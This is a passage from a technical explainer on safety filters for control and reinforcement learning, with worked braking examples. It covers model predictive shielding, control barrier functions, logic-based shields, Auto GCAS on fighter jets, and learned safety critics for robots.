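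When there are disturbances, the filter has to replace the single simulated path with the forward-reachable set, which contains every state the system might reach at each future step. It accepts an action only if none of these states is a failure and every state reachable at the last step is in the terminal set. If the brakes of the car in the example can slow it at anything from 4 to 5 m/s², the car could stop anywhere between 5.2 and 7.95 metres from the wall. For complicated systems, engineers usually have to enclose the reachable states in a larger set that is easier to compute, which makes the filter more cautious.

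The same idea works in places the agent has not seen. A robot in an unmapped building can treat all space as occupied until its sensors confirm that the space is free. The filter accepts an action only if the robot can still brake to a stop inside the confirmed free space. Hsu and colleagues show that their theorem covers this case, provided the robot starts at rest in free space, its dynamics are known and nothing else in the building moves.

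A neural network can supply the fallback without engineers having to trust it, because the monitor accepts a path from the network only if it passes a check in simulation. If the next path fails, the agent continues along the last one that passed.

### Searching for a safe plan

Another way to reduce unnecessary interventions is to search for an escape route at every step instead of testing a fixed one. The predictive safety filter, which Wabersich and Zeilinger developed, does this by solving an optimisation problem. It looks for a plan of H actions a₀, a₁, …, a_{H−1} that solves

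minimise ‖a₀ − a_task‖²

subject to ŝₖ ∉ F̂ for k = 0, …, H − 1, and ŝ_H ∈ Ω̂.

a_task is the action that the task policy proposes, and ŝₖ is the predicted state after k steps. Without disturbances, F̂ is the failure set and Ω̂ is a known safe set. The plan must avoid F̂ and end in Ω̂, but only its first action needs to be close to a_task. If some safe plan begins with a_task, the optimum is zero and the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, the filter applies the closest first action it can find. It solves the problem again at the next step, and if the solver fails, the agent continues with the previous plan.

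At 20 metres and 14 m/s, the switching filter overrode a request for acceleration and braked at 5 m/s². With a long enough horizon, a predictive filter would brake at only about 3.6 m/s², the gentlest braking that keeps the car viable. But this uses up nearly all of the car's spare margin, so it has to brake almost fully from the next step on.

The predictive filter can accept actions that model predictive shielding rejects, because it may find a better escape than the fixed fallback. It still requires each escape to reach Ω̂ within H steps. If Ω̂ contains only states of rest and the whole plan lasts one second, the car's speed limit is again 5 m/s. The method also needs a fast, reliable solver, which is hard to get for a robot with many joints and a nonlinear model.

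Disturbances push the real system away from the plan. Tube-based filters add a tracking controller to correct this drift, and engineers calculate how far the system can still stray. The possible deviations form a tube around the planned path. To allow for them, the plan must avoid a failure set F̂ that is larger than the real one and end in a terminal set Ω̂ that is smaller than the real one. The plan can also use only part of the available control effort, because the rest is reserved for the tracking controller.

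Suppose the tracking controller can keep the car within half a metre of its planned position if it has 1 m/s² of braking in reserve. The plan must then treat the wall as half a metre closer and brake at no more than 4 m/s². The highest speed allowed 20 metres from the wall falls from 14.1 to about 12.5 m/s. A tube computed in advance must be wide enough for the worst case at every point of every plan, so it often reserves room that the car does not need.

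### An automatic rescue for fighter pilots

The best-known filter of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), keeps human pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes, called "controlled flight into terrain", often happen because the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious. They account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). The US Air Force began equipping its operational F-16s with Auto GCAS in 2014.

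Here, the pilot is the task policy. The fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The monitor continually predicts the path of this manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer. When the predicted path touches the buffered terrain, the system takes over and keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

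In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona fainted in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Before the system entered service, engineers evaluated it on 103 flights. According to Air Combat Command, it performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this type. The F-35 now has the system too, and Aviation Week reported in 2026 that the US Navy was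 about to install it on the Super Hornet and the Growler.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Pilots can switch the system off, and during its development one pilot said that a single false alarm would probably make them do so. The designers therefore needed to know how late a recovery must start for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew toward the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that the system should take over only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before it would be too late for the recovery manoeuvre to clear the ground.

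These priorities also limit the guarantee. Auto GCAS does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, if the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or if a subsystem it depends on has failed. The theorem assumes that the fallback is always available, but engineers deliberately disable it where an unexpected manoeuvre could itself cause an accident.

A filter with a single fallback also excludes some viable states. For example, a pilot in a narrow valley might escape by turning where a straight pull-up would hit the slope ahead. A filter with several fallbacks can accept an action if at least one of them would still work afterwards. A related system for preventing aircraft collisions evaluates nine manoeuvres. Some designs wait until only one manoeuvre would still work and then perform it.

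### A walking robot that filters its footsteps

A safety filter is harder to design for a legged robot than for an aircraft with one simple recovery manoeuvre, because the robot has many joints and keeps making and breaking contact with the ground. In *Shield-Loco*, Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) built a predictive filter for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. A policy trained by reinforcement learning turns desired foot positions into joint movements 50 times per second. The filter changes only the foot positions given to the policy.

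Before each new plan, the filter simulates the robot's next five footsteps with a detailed physics model. If the robot would hit an obstacle, the filter generates 512 variations of the planned foot positions, simulates all of them and moves the plan toward the best ones. It repeats this three times. The whole process runs about three times per second on one graphics card, while the walking policy keeps following the latest plan.

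Shirwatkar and colleagues tested the filter in a simulated space cluttered with objects the robot must not step on, such as phones, packages and cables. With the filter, the robot still touched an obstacle in about 30 time steps per episode, fewer than with no filter or with a Hamilton–Jacobi filter or a control barrier function based on a much simpler model of the robot. Most of the remaining contacts occurred while a leg was swinging or when the walking policy took an extra step, even though the planned foot positions were safe.

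More computation made the results worse. When one version of the filter refined each plan six times instead of three, its computing time rose from 259 to 639 milliseconds and the number of time steps with contact rose from 29 to 46. The robot kept moving during the computation, so the plan was out of date by the time it was ready. A longer horizon often had the same effect. The proof for safety filters assumes that the monitor finishes before the agent acts, and a slow filter on a moving robot violates that assumption.

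On the real robot, planning took about 200 milliseconds for six footsteps and 400 for eight, and every run succeeded. But Shirwatkar and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee. Their optimiser penalises collisions but does not forbid them, so it may return a plan that contains one, and the plan does not have to end in a known safe set. The filter also requires the position and shape of every obstacle in advance.

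## How do control barrier functions and shields relate to the viability kernel?

A switching filter does nothing until the agent reaches the edge of the safe set, then overrides it completely. A filter built on a control barrier function intervenes earlier and makes smaller corrections, because it limits how fast the agent may approach that edge. It protects whatever safe set the designer can describe with a suitable formula, which is often smaller than the viability kernel. A shield is a filter for a model with finitely many states. The designer writes the safety rule in a formal logic, and a program computes the whole viability kernel of that model.

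### Nagumo's boundary condition

In 1942 Mitio Nagumo studied when the solutions of a differential equation stay inside a given set. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) makes his German paper available in English. Nagumo proved that from every point of a closed set some solution stays in the set, at least for a while, if and only if the velocity at each point leads to other points of the set or comes arbitrarily close to doing so. This condition always holds in the interior, so it needs to be checked only on the boundary.

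Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the form that engineers use today. Describe the set by a smooth function h that is zero on the boundary, positive inside and negative outside, with a slope that does not vanish on the boundary. Let ḣ be the rate at which h changes as the system moves. Then

the system never leaves the set if and only if ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0.

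Mathematicians rediscovered this condition several times, among them Bony and Brezis around 1970.

Nagumo's equations had no agent in them. With an agent, the condition becomes that at every boundary state some available action gives ḣ ≥ 0. For the braking car, let h be the margin d − v²/10, and let u be the acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes and cannot go below −5 m/s². While the car approaches the wall,

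ḣ = −v − vu/5 = −v(1 + u/5).

On the boundary, ḣ ≥ 0 requires full braking (u = −5). Inside the set, Nagumo's condition does not restrict u. A controller that enforced only this condition would let the car accelerate until it reached the boundary and then brake fully, as the switching filter does.

Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere would also keep the car safe, but the car would have to brake fully whenever it moved toward the wall, even from a kilometre away. The first control barrier functions, which Wieland and Allgöwer proposed in 2007, effectively imposed this condition. Ames and colleagues consider it stronger than necessary.

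### Limiting the speed of approach

The current definition lies between these two extremes. A function h is a control barrier function if, at every state s of its set, some available action a satisfies

ḣ(s, a) ≥ −α(h(s)).

The designer chooses α, which must be strictly increasing with α(0) = 0. On the boundary the right-hand side is zero, so the inequality reduces to Nagumo's condition. Further inside, the larger h is, the faster it may fall. If there are disturbances, the inequality must hold for the worst of them.

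The simplest choice is α(h) = κh with a positive constant κ. The margin can then shrink no faster than an exponential curve:

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−κt).

The margin never reaches zero, and at least 37% of it is left after 1/κ seconds. Ames and colleagues trace the idea to viability theory, where it appeared with κ = 1. In *Viscosity CBFs*, Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert (2025) regard this bound on how fast the state can approach the boundary as the real advantage of barrier functions, since Nagumo's theorem is enough to check whether a set is controlled-invariant.

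At each control step the filter looks for the permitted action closest to the one that the task policy proposes:

minimise ‖a − a_task‖²

subject to ḣ(s, a) ≥ −α(h(s)).

In many machines, the action a is a force or torque that enters the equations of motion linearly. The constraint is then linear in a and the objective is quadratic, so the filter's optimization problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably. The theorem on fallback policies also covers this filter. Hsu and colleagues treat the action that raises h fastest as its implicit fallback.

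For the car, the inequality −v(1 + u/5) ≥ −κh rearranges to

u ≤ 5(κh/v − 1).

The filter applies the requested acceleration or this limit, whichever is lower. When the car is 20 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the margin h is 10 metres, so the limit is 5(κ − 1). For the same distance and four values of κ, the table gives the limit at 10 m/s, the limit at 14 m/s (where h is only 40 centimetres), and the highest speed at which the filter still lets the car coast.

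| κ (per second) | Limit on u at 10 m/s | Limit on u at 14 m/s | Highest coasting speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.5 m/s² | −4.9 m/s² | 7.3 m/s |
| 1 | 0 | −4.9 m/s² | 10.0 m/s |
| 2 | +5 m/s² | −4.7 m/s² | 11.9 m/s |
| 10 | +45 m/s² (no effect) | −3.6 m/s² | 13.7 m/s |

All four filters keep the car in the same set, the viability kernel, which allows speeds up to 14.1 m/s at this distance. But at 10 m/s the first filter brakes at half strength, while the third lets the car accelerate as hard as its engine can. A barrier-function filter may therefore be too cautious because of α, even if its safe set is as large as possible. An engineer can correct that by changing one number, without computing a new set.

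A larger κ makes the car brake later and harder. The length of the control step also limits κ, because the inequality assumes that the filter can react continuously. In one step of length Δt the margin may fall by about κhΔt, which is more than the whole margin if κ exceeds 1/Δt. Hsu and colleagues therefore require α(h) < h/Δt. For a controller that acts every tenth of a second, κ must stay below 10. If κ is 20 instead, the filter requires only 2.1 m/s² of braking at 14 m/s, and a tenth of a second later the car is 39 centimetres short of the distance it needs to stop.

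The gradual limit also removes the chatter in the earlier example, where a car on a clear road must not exceed 15 m/s. In this case h = 15 − v, and the constraint is u ≤ κ(15 − v). With κ = 2, the car may use full throttle up to 12.5 m/s. At 14.8 m/s it may still accelerate at up to 0.4 m/s², so it approaches 15 m/s smoothly, whereas the switching filter alternated between full throttle and full braking.

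Ames and colleagues point out that the inequality can also bring the system back into the set. If noise or a modelling error pushes the system slightly out, h becomes negative and the inequality requires it to rise. This works only if the set is smaller than the kernel. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that no policy can guarantee safety from a state outside the kernel. Using h = d − v²/5, which assumes half the real braking power, gives up some speed but allows the system to recover. At 20 metres and 10.5 m/s, this h is about −2, and full braking raises it at 10.5 metres per second.

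### Why a valid barrier function is hard to find

The quadratic program is easy to solve, but someone has to choose h first. The distance to the wall, h = d, is unsuitable because its rate of change, −v, does not contain the acceleration, so the car's action cannot affect whether the inequality holds at a given instant. With κ = 1, the inequality holds at 20 metres and 16 m/s, even though the car can no longer avoid the wall.

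The relative degree of h is the number of times one has to differentiate it before the action appears. For d it is two, because acceleration changes the distance only by changing the speed. Position constraints have this problem in most robots, which move by force or torque. *State Feedback Controllers with Operational Constraints* (2025) likewise reworks each constraint according to its relative degree until it depends directly on the control input.

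Ames and colleagues present a systematic way of doing this, the exponential control barrier function. For the car it combines distance and speed in a second function, ν = p₁d − v, and then imposes the barrier inequality on ν with a constant p₂. The result is

u ≤ p₁p₂d − (p₁ + p₂)v.

The car has to start in both the set where d ≥ 0 and the set where v ≤ p₁d, and the filter then keeps it in their intersection. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) proves the corresponding result for a chain of several such sets.

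This method makes the action appear in the constraint, but it does not account for the limit on braking. With p₁ = p₂ = 1, a car 20 metres from the wall at 18 m/s is in both sets, yet the constraint requires 16 m/s² of braking and the car's maximum is 5. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.5, the car can always satisfy the constraint within 20 metres of the wall, but its speed at 20 metres is limited to 10 m/s, although the kernel allows 14.1.

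Ames and colleagues also describe using exponential barrier functions on DURUS, a simulated two-legged robot that had to walk across stepping stones. The foot has to be on the next stone only at the end of a step, but a barrier function's condition has to hold at every moment. The designers therefore drew two circles and required the swinging foot to stay inside one and outside the other, so that any path it took between them would end on the stone. Both constraints concern position, so both have relative degree two.

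Including speed in h avoids the relative-degree problem, but the brakes may still be too weak to keep h from becoming negative. For adaptive cruise control, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τv, where D is the distance to the vehicle ahead, v is the car's speed and τ is a minimum time gap. With τ = 2 seconds, this is the two-second rule. Suppose the vehicle ahead is stationary and the car can brake at no more than 5 m/s². On the boundary, ḣ = −v − 2u must be at least zero, where u is the car's acceleration. The car must therefore brake at v/2 or harder, which is possible only at speeds up to 10 m/s. At 30 m/s and 60 metres, the car obeys the two-second rule exactly but needs 90 metres to stop. A quadratic program that includes the real braking limit has no solution there. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) warn in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* that a function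 that ignores such limits can leave the filter without a permitted action at any time.

A more dependable way to construct a barrier function starts from an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve. Let h(s) be the smallest distance to failure if the system performs this manoeuvre from state s onward. Under mild conditions h is a valid barrier function, because the manoeuvre always satisfies the inequality. For full braking, h is d − v²/10. The set it defines consists of the states from which the manoeuvre would succeed, the same states that model predictive shielding identifies by simulation. But the filter also needs the slope of h. Without a formula for h, a computer has to estimate the slope from many simulations, which takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables.

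If the dynamics are polynomial, a computer can search for h directly. A polynomial that is a sum of squares is never negative, and efficient software can find such sums. Ames and colleagues turn the requirements on h into sum-of-squares conditions. Some of the unknowns multiply each other, so the program alternates between two groups of unknowns, fixing one and solving for the other. This method has produced barrier functions for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control.

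A hand-made barrier function can miss much of the viability kernel, as a pendulum studied by Oh and colleagues shows. A motor of limited strength has to keep the pendulum within 60 degrees of upright while a bounded force disturbs it. They compared the kernel with two barrier functions. The first came from earlier work that set no limit on the motor, so they treated it only as a heuristic. They derived the second from an evasive manoeuvre. At the upright position, the first allows the pendulum to swing at up to 0.5 radians per second and the second at up to 0.98. According to the pendulum's equations, the motor can still catch it at about 3.0. Both filters kept the pendulum safe in all 20 test runs under worst-case disturbances, so the small sets restricted its motion without making it any safer in the test.

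Most machines have to satisfy several constraints, and two that can each be satisfied alone can still conflict. For example, a car may have to brake for a wall and accelerate away from a lorry behind it at the same time. Engineers sometimes merge several barrier functions into one, but *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this may shrink the safe set and still doesn't guarantee that a permitted action exists.

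Mestres and colleagues mainly try to avoid running a solver for the quadratic program at every control step. In aerospace, engineers would have to certify the solver for every possible flight scenario. In reinforcement learning, training runs many simulations in parallel, and the filter has to check every action in each. When the binding constraints are known, the best action can be calculated from a formula. Their filter uses the same formula until a simple test shows that the set of binding constraints has changed, then calls the solver. The method assumes that the quadratic program has a solution, so it does not help with finding a valid h.

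### The value function as a barrier function

The set defined by a valid barrier function is safe, so it lies inside the viability kernel, but the definition does not require it to be smaller than the kernel. Ames and colleagues prove a converse for closed and bounded sets. If some controller keeps the system inside such a set, and h is a smooth function that describes the set and has a non-zero slope on the boundary, then h satisfies the barrier inequality for some α. Barrier functions tend to leave out part of the kernel because designers cannot find a formula for all of it.

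The safety value function V describes the kernel exactly. The best avoiding policy never lets V decrease, so in every state of the kernel some action gives

V̇ ≥ 0 ≥ −α(V),

whatever α is. Both Choi and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues conclude that V is a valid barrier function if it is differentiable. For the car, V is d − v²/10 while it approaches the wall and d otherwise, and the two pieces join smoothly at v = 0. The h of the worked example was therefore the safety value function all along.

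In many systems V has creases, where its slope is not well defined. For example, a robot heading straight for a pillar can pass it on the left or on the right. V is the larger of the margins that the two routes leave, so it has a crease where the margins are equal. Hirsch and colleagues extend the definition of a barrier function to functions with creases by testing the inequality on smooth functions that touch h from above. They prove that these "viscosity" barrier functions are exactly the continuous functions that guarantee both invariance and a bounded speed of approach. The larger of two viscosity barrier functions is also a viscosity barrier function, so a designer with one for passing on the left and another for passing on the right can combine them without losing either escape route.

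Choi and colleagues went in the opposite direction and changed the value function to suit the barrier inequality. Their control barrier-value function is, for a horizon T,

B(s) = the largest value of min over t ≤ T of e^(γt)g(sₜ) that the agent can secure against the worst disturbance,

where g is the margin function and γ ≥ 0. With γ = 0, this is the ordinary safety value function. A positive γ multiplies later margins by a growing factor, so a path loses nothing in value if its margin shrinks no faster than e^(−γt). The factor never changes the sign of a margin, and B is therefore non-negative in exactly the same states as V. The filter keeps the full safe set for the chosen horizon and gains a gradual intervention. But the function still comes from a Hamilton–Jacobi computation, with the same limit on the number of state variables.

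In discrete time the creases do not matter, because no one has to take a slope. Oh and colleagues require that, for every disturbance w,

V(f(s, a, w)) ≥ β(V(s)),

where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r. The best avoiding action keeps V from falling, so some action always passes. Suppose β(r) = 0.9r, which means that one step may use up at most a tenth of the margin. At 20 metres and 10 m/s the car has V = 10 and must keep at least 9. Coasting for a tenth of a second leaves exactly 9 metres, so the filter allows it. Full acceleration leaves 7.95, so the filter blocks it. With β(r) = 0.5r the car may accelerate fully. As β approaches zero, the filter becomes the least-restrictive one.

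Oh and colleagues tested this filter on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, using a value function learned by a neural network. An adversary trained to make the robot fall could push it with up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the gradual filter, in 38% with a switching filter and in 16% with no filter. Oh and colleagues attribute the gap partly to timing, because a switching filter intervenes only when the estimated value is almost zero, where even a small error in the estimate can lead to failure. The gradual filter also used an additional network that predicted the worst push for each action, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

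### Shields as winning strategies in a game

A shield is built from a model with finitely many states and actions. For each state and action, the model lists every possible next state, without probabilities. Computer scientists treat this as a game in which the controller picks an action and the environment then picks one of those states. The controller wins if the safety rule holds forever.

The designer usually writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, "always d ≥ 0" means that the car never enters the wall. Some rules depend on the past as well as the present state, such as "always, if the warning light is on, the speed is at most 1 at the next step". A program translates such a rule into a small automaton, which tracks what the rule currently requires, and adds the automaton's state to the model's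 state. In the enlarged model, the rule is again a set of forbidden states.

The synthesis is then the elimination algorithm for the viability kernel, with the environment choosing the disturbance. In a toy example, a car has 0 to 9 free cells in front of it and a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step, which makes 40 states. At each step the controller lowers the speed by one, keeps it or raises it by one, and the car then moves at the new speed. If the car moves, the environment may push it one cell further. The car crashes if it has to move more cells than are free.

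- In the first round, the program deletes the states in which every action may lead to a crash at once. A car at speed 3 can slow to 2 and may then move three cells, so the states with 0, 1 or 2 free cells go. At speed 2 it may still move two cells after braking, so the states with 0 or 1 free cells go.
- In the second round, a car at speed 3 with 3 or 4 free cells can survive the next step. But even if it brakes, it may arrive at speed 2 with 0 or 1 free cells, and the first round deleted those states. The program deletes these two states as well.
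- The third round deletes nothing.

The 33 remaining states form the winning region, which is the viability kernel of the model. In these states, the car has at least 2 free cells at speed 2 and at least 5 at speed 3. At lower speeds it can always stop.

The shield is a table of the actions that keep the car in this region whatever the environment does. At speed 2 with 5 free cells, the car may slow down or keep its speed. Speeding up would put it at speed 3 with 1 or 2 free cells, which is outside the region. With 4 free cells it has to slow down, because if it kept its speed, a push could leave it at speed 2 with one free cell. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) calls such a shield "maximally permissive", since it forbids an action only when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. In control theory terms, it is the least-restrictive filter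 for the finite model.

Adding the warning-light rule would shrink the region further. The light may come on at any time, and a car at speed 3 cannot slow to speed 1 in one step, so the program would delete every state with speed 3, however far the car is from the wall.

### Before or after the agent's choice

Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields into reinforcement learning with *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018) and described two places to put one. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. For example, at speed 2 with 5 free cells, the toy agent could choose between slowing down and keeping its speed. A post-posed shield lets the agent propose any action, then replaces unsafe ones with safe ones.

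Preemptive and post-posed shields give the same safety guarantee. A preemptive shield requires a learning algorithm that can handle a set of available actions that changes from state to state. A post-posed shield works with any agent, even one whose inner workings are unknown, but the agent may receive a reward for an action other than the one it proposed.

A worst-case shield can become useless if the environment can do something disastrous but very unlikely, because hardly any state may then be winning. Probabilistic shields use a model with transition probabilities instead. For each action, a program computes the lowest probability of failure the agent can still achieve after taking it, often counting only failures within a fixed number of steps. The shield blocks the action if this risk exceeds a threshold or is much higher than the risk of the safest alternative.

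Suppose the environment pushes the toy car with a probability of 10% at each step, independently of the other steps. At speed 2 with 4 free cells, the worst-case shield forbids the car to keep its speed. However, keeping it leads to a crash only if the environment pushes the car on this step and again while it brakes, which has a probability of 1%. A shield with a threshold of 5% therefore allows the action, while one with a threshold of 0.5% forbids it. Both forbid speeding up, because a crash would then be certain. The higher threshold gives the car more freedom, but the threshold limits only the risk of each decision, not the risk of the whole run.

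### Rules about acceleration and jerk

Some rules limit how the state changes over time. For example, strong acceleration or a sudden change in acceleration, called jerk, can hurt a car's passengers even without a collision. Cano and colleagues construct shields for such rules from positions alone. Two successive positions determine a speed, three an acceleration and four a jerk, so a rule about the k-th derivative of position is a rule about the last k + 1 positions.

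In the basic model, the controller directly chooses how far the car moves at each step, so keeping it out of the wall is easy. If acceleration is limited, a car that gets near the wall too fast can no longer avoid hitting it. The shield here reconstructs speed from memory, whereas the earlier car model included speed in its state. Exponential barrier functions handle the same physical problem by adding derivatives of h.

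The obvious method treats every sequence of k + 1 positions as one state and solves the usual game. Cano and colleagues prove that a memory of k positions is enough, because the candidate next position completes the sequence. They also prove that for k ≥ 2 less memory is not always enough. In their counterexample, the controller receives a bit from the environment, passes through k − 1 identical cells, and must then reproduce the bit, which is no longer in memory if the controller stores only k − 1 positions.

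Another method solves the rules step by step, first for position, then speed, then acceleration, and discards every sequence that already loses under a simpler rule. On a grid of about 20 by 20 positions, the obvious method took 53 seconds and 4.7 GB, the method with the shorter memory took 8 seconds and 0.8 GB, and the step-by-step method took 2.5 seconds and 0.13 GB. All three produce equally permissive shields. The saving depends on how much the simpler rules eliminate. On another grid of the same size, where the first elimination step removed nothing, the step-by-step method was slightly slower than the method with the shorter memory.

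The exact computation soon becomes impractical. On a grid of about 540 by 120 positions, only the step-by-step method finished within the one-minute limit. With a faster car and looser rules on the same grid, no method did. The running time can grow with the number of positions to the power k + 1, so each additional derivative can multiply it by the number of positions. In simulated drives, shields that covered more derivatives kept the car away from high speeds and sharp turns, and the car took longer to finish.

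### Four kinds of filter compared

Shields and reachability filters compute a kernel in advance, which limits the size of the systems they can handle. Barrier functions and predictive filters can handle larger systems, but a designer first has to find a valid h for a barrier function or a terminal safe set for a predictive filter. The table compares the standard version of each method.

| | Reachability filter | Barrier-function filter | Predictive filter | Shield |
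|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored in advance | Safety value function on a grid | Formula for h and a choice of α | Terminal safe set, plus a tube if there are disturbances | Permitted actions for each model state |
| Model needed | Dynamics and disturbance bounds | Smooth dynamics, usually linear in the action | Dynamics simple enough to optimise at every step | Finite model listing all possible next states |
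| State space handled | Up to about six continuous variables | Many variables, if someone finds a valid h | Many variables, if the solver is fast enough | Finite, growing exponentially with the number of variables |
| Intervention | Switches to the fallback at the kernel's boundary | Makes the smallest change that limits the speed of approach | Makes the smallest change that leaves a safe plan | Removes or replaces forbidden actions |
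| Guarantee | Stays in the kernel under all disturbances within the bounds | Stays in the set of h, if h is valid under the actuator limits | Avoids failure, if a safe plan exists at the start | Satisfies the logical rule in every run of the model |

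## How can a safe set be learned from experience?

Every filter described so far needs a model, a hand-made function or a precomputed set. For a robot with dozens of joints, engineers may have only the machine or a simulator that returns the next state for a given state and action. They can still collect transitions from it and train a neural network, called a safety critic, to predict how close the system will come to failure. A safety critic needs no grid, so it can handle far more than six state variables. But most training methods can learn where failure becomes unavoidable only if their data include failures.

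### Why the safety recursion needs a discount

Standard reinforcement learning starts with a guess and corrects it after each transition. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When the agent takes a in s, receives the reward r and arrives in s′, the algorithm known as Q-learning moves its estimate of Q(s, a) toward

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

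Because the discount factor γ is less than 1, repeated updates converge to the same answer from any initial guess. If two guesses differ by at most 10 anywhere, one round of updates leaves them at most 10γ apart, the next at most 10γ², and so on. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction.

The recursion for the safety value function is not a contraction, so repeating the update need not shrink the error in a wrong guess. Without disturbances, the recursion is V(s) = min{g(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}. Suppose a car stands 20 metres from a wall and an untrained network gives every state the value −7. The update returns min{20, −7} = −7, however often the algorithm repeats it. As long as g never falls below −7, the function that equals −7 everywhere solves the recursion exactly, although it implies that failure is unavoidable from every state. The grid computation avoids such false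 solutions by starting from V = g and working downward. A network lacks this protection because it starts from random weights and makes new errors as it learns.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem with a discounted recursion:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)}.

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ it ends at once and only the present margin counts. Otherwise the usual recursion applies. The update is a contraction because Q appears on its right-hand side only when multiplied by γ. For the standing car with γ = 0.9, repeated updates change the wrong value of −7 to 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × (−7) = −4.3, then to −1.87,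 and the value approaches 20.

Fisac and colleagues checked the results of Q-learning against exact and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, the largest of which was a running robot called the half-cheetah. The method can learn from transitions produced by any policy, but someone has to supply the margin g for every state. The data must also include failures, because g is negative only in failure states.

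### What the discount does to the boundary

Discounting changes the value from the smallest margin ahead to an average over the times at which the episode might end, so a large margin now can outweigh a failure later. Suppose an agent cannot avoid failure, and whatever it does, its margins will be 4, 3, 2, 1 and then −1 from then on. The table gives the value of each state, calculated from right to left.

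| Margin g | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value without a discount | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Value with γ = 0.99 | −0.86 | −0.91 | −0.95 | −0.98 | −1 |
| Value with γ = 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.17 | −0.52 | −0.80 | −1 |

With γ = 0.9, the state just before the failure has the value 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. Three steps earlier the value is positive, so a filter that checks only the sign would accept a state from which failure is certain. The same happens with the car that is 20 metres from the wall at 16 m/s. Its true value is −5.6, because it needs 25.6 metres to stop. If it brakes fully and the controller acts every tenth of a second, its discounted value is −2.9 with γ = 0.99 and +9.7 with γ = 0.9.

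This error can only make the computed value too high, because the present margin g(s) that is mixed in is never smaller than the true value V(s). The discounted set therefore contains the whole viability kernel and possibly some doomed states. Raising γ toward 1 during training reduces the error but also weakens the contraction that keeps learning stable.

Hsu and colleagues avoid the problem by also requiring the agent to reach a target. An episode that ends early counts as a success only if the agent has already reached the target, so discounting makes the computed set too small instead of too large. If the target is a safe set, such as the states in which a car stands still, the agent can stay there forever once it arrives. However, the method excludes states from which the agent can avoid failure but cannot reach the target.

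Another solution is to discount the margins themselves. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with time. They develop this for reaching a target and note that avoiding failure works the same way. For safety, the recursion becomes

V(s) = min{g(s), γ max over a of V(f(s, a))}.

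This is a contraction, and it also keeps the boundary exact, because a positive factor never changes a sign. With γ = 0.9, the doomed states in the table get the values −0.66, −0.73, −0.81, −0.9 and −1. But a state 50 steps before the same failure has the value −0.005, which a neural network can hardly learn to distinguish reliably from zero, the value of every viable state.

Some methods need no discount. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) first learns the value for a short horizon, then extends the horizon in stages, as the grid computation does.

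One-step updates are also weak because they move information about a failure back only one step at a time. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore updates each state from a longer stretch of recorded experience. It takes the smallest margin over the next n steps, where n is random and averages 100. It also includes the network's estimate for the last state, but only with a probability that falls as n grows. Sometimes leaving the estimate out makes the update a contraction without discounting the recorded margins.

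They tested this on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. In simulation, random events pushed the robot toward a fall or a collision, so the training data contained many failures. They also pushed the real robot and threw balls at it. The table shows how often each critic classified a state as safe when a failure followed.

| Test | One-step discounted critic | Multi-step critic |
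|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 60% | 6.5% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 60% | 6.1% |
| Real robot, pushes | 45% | 20% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 72% | 31% |

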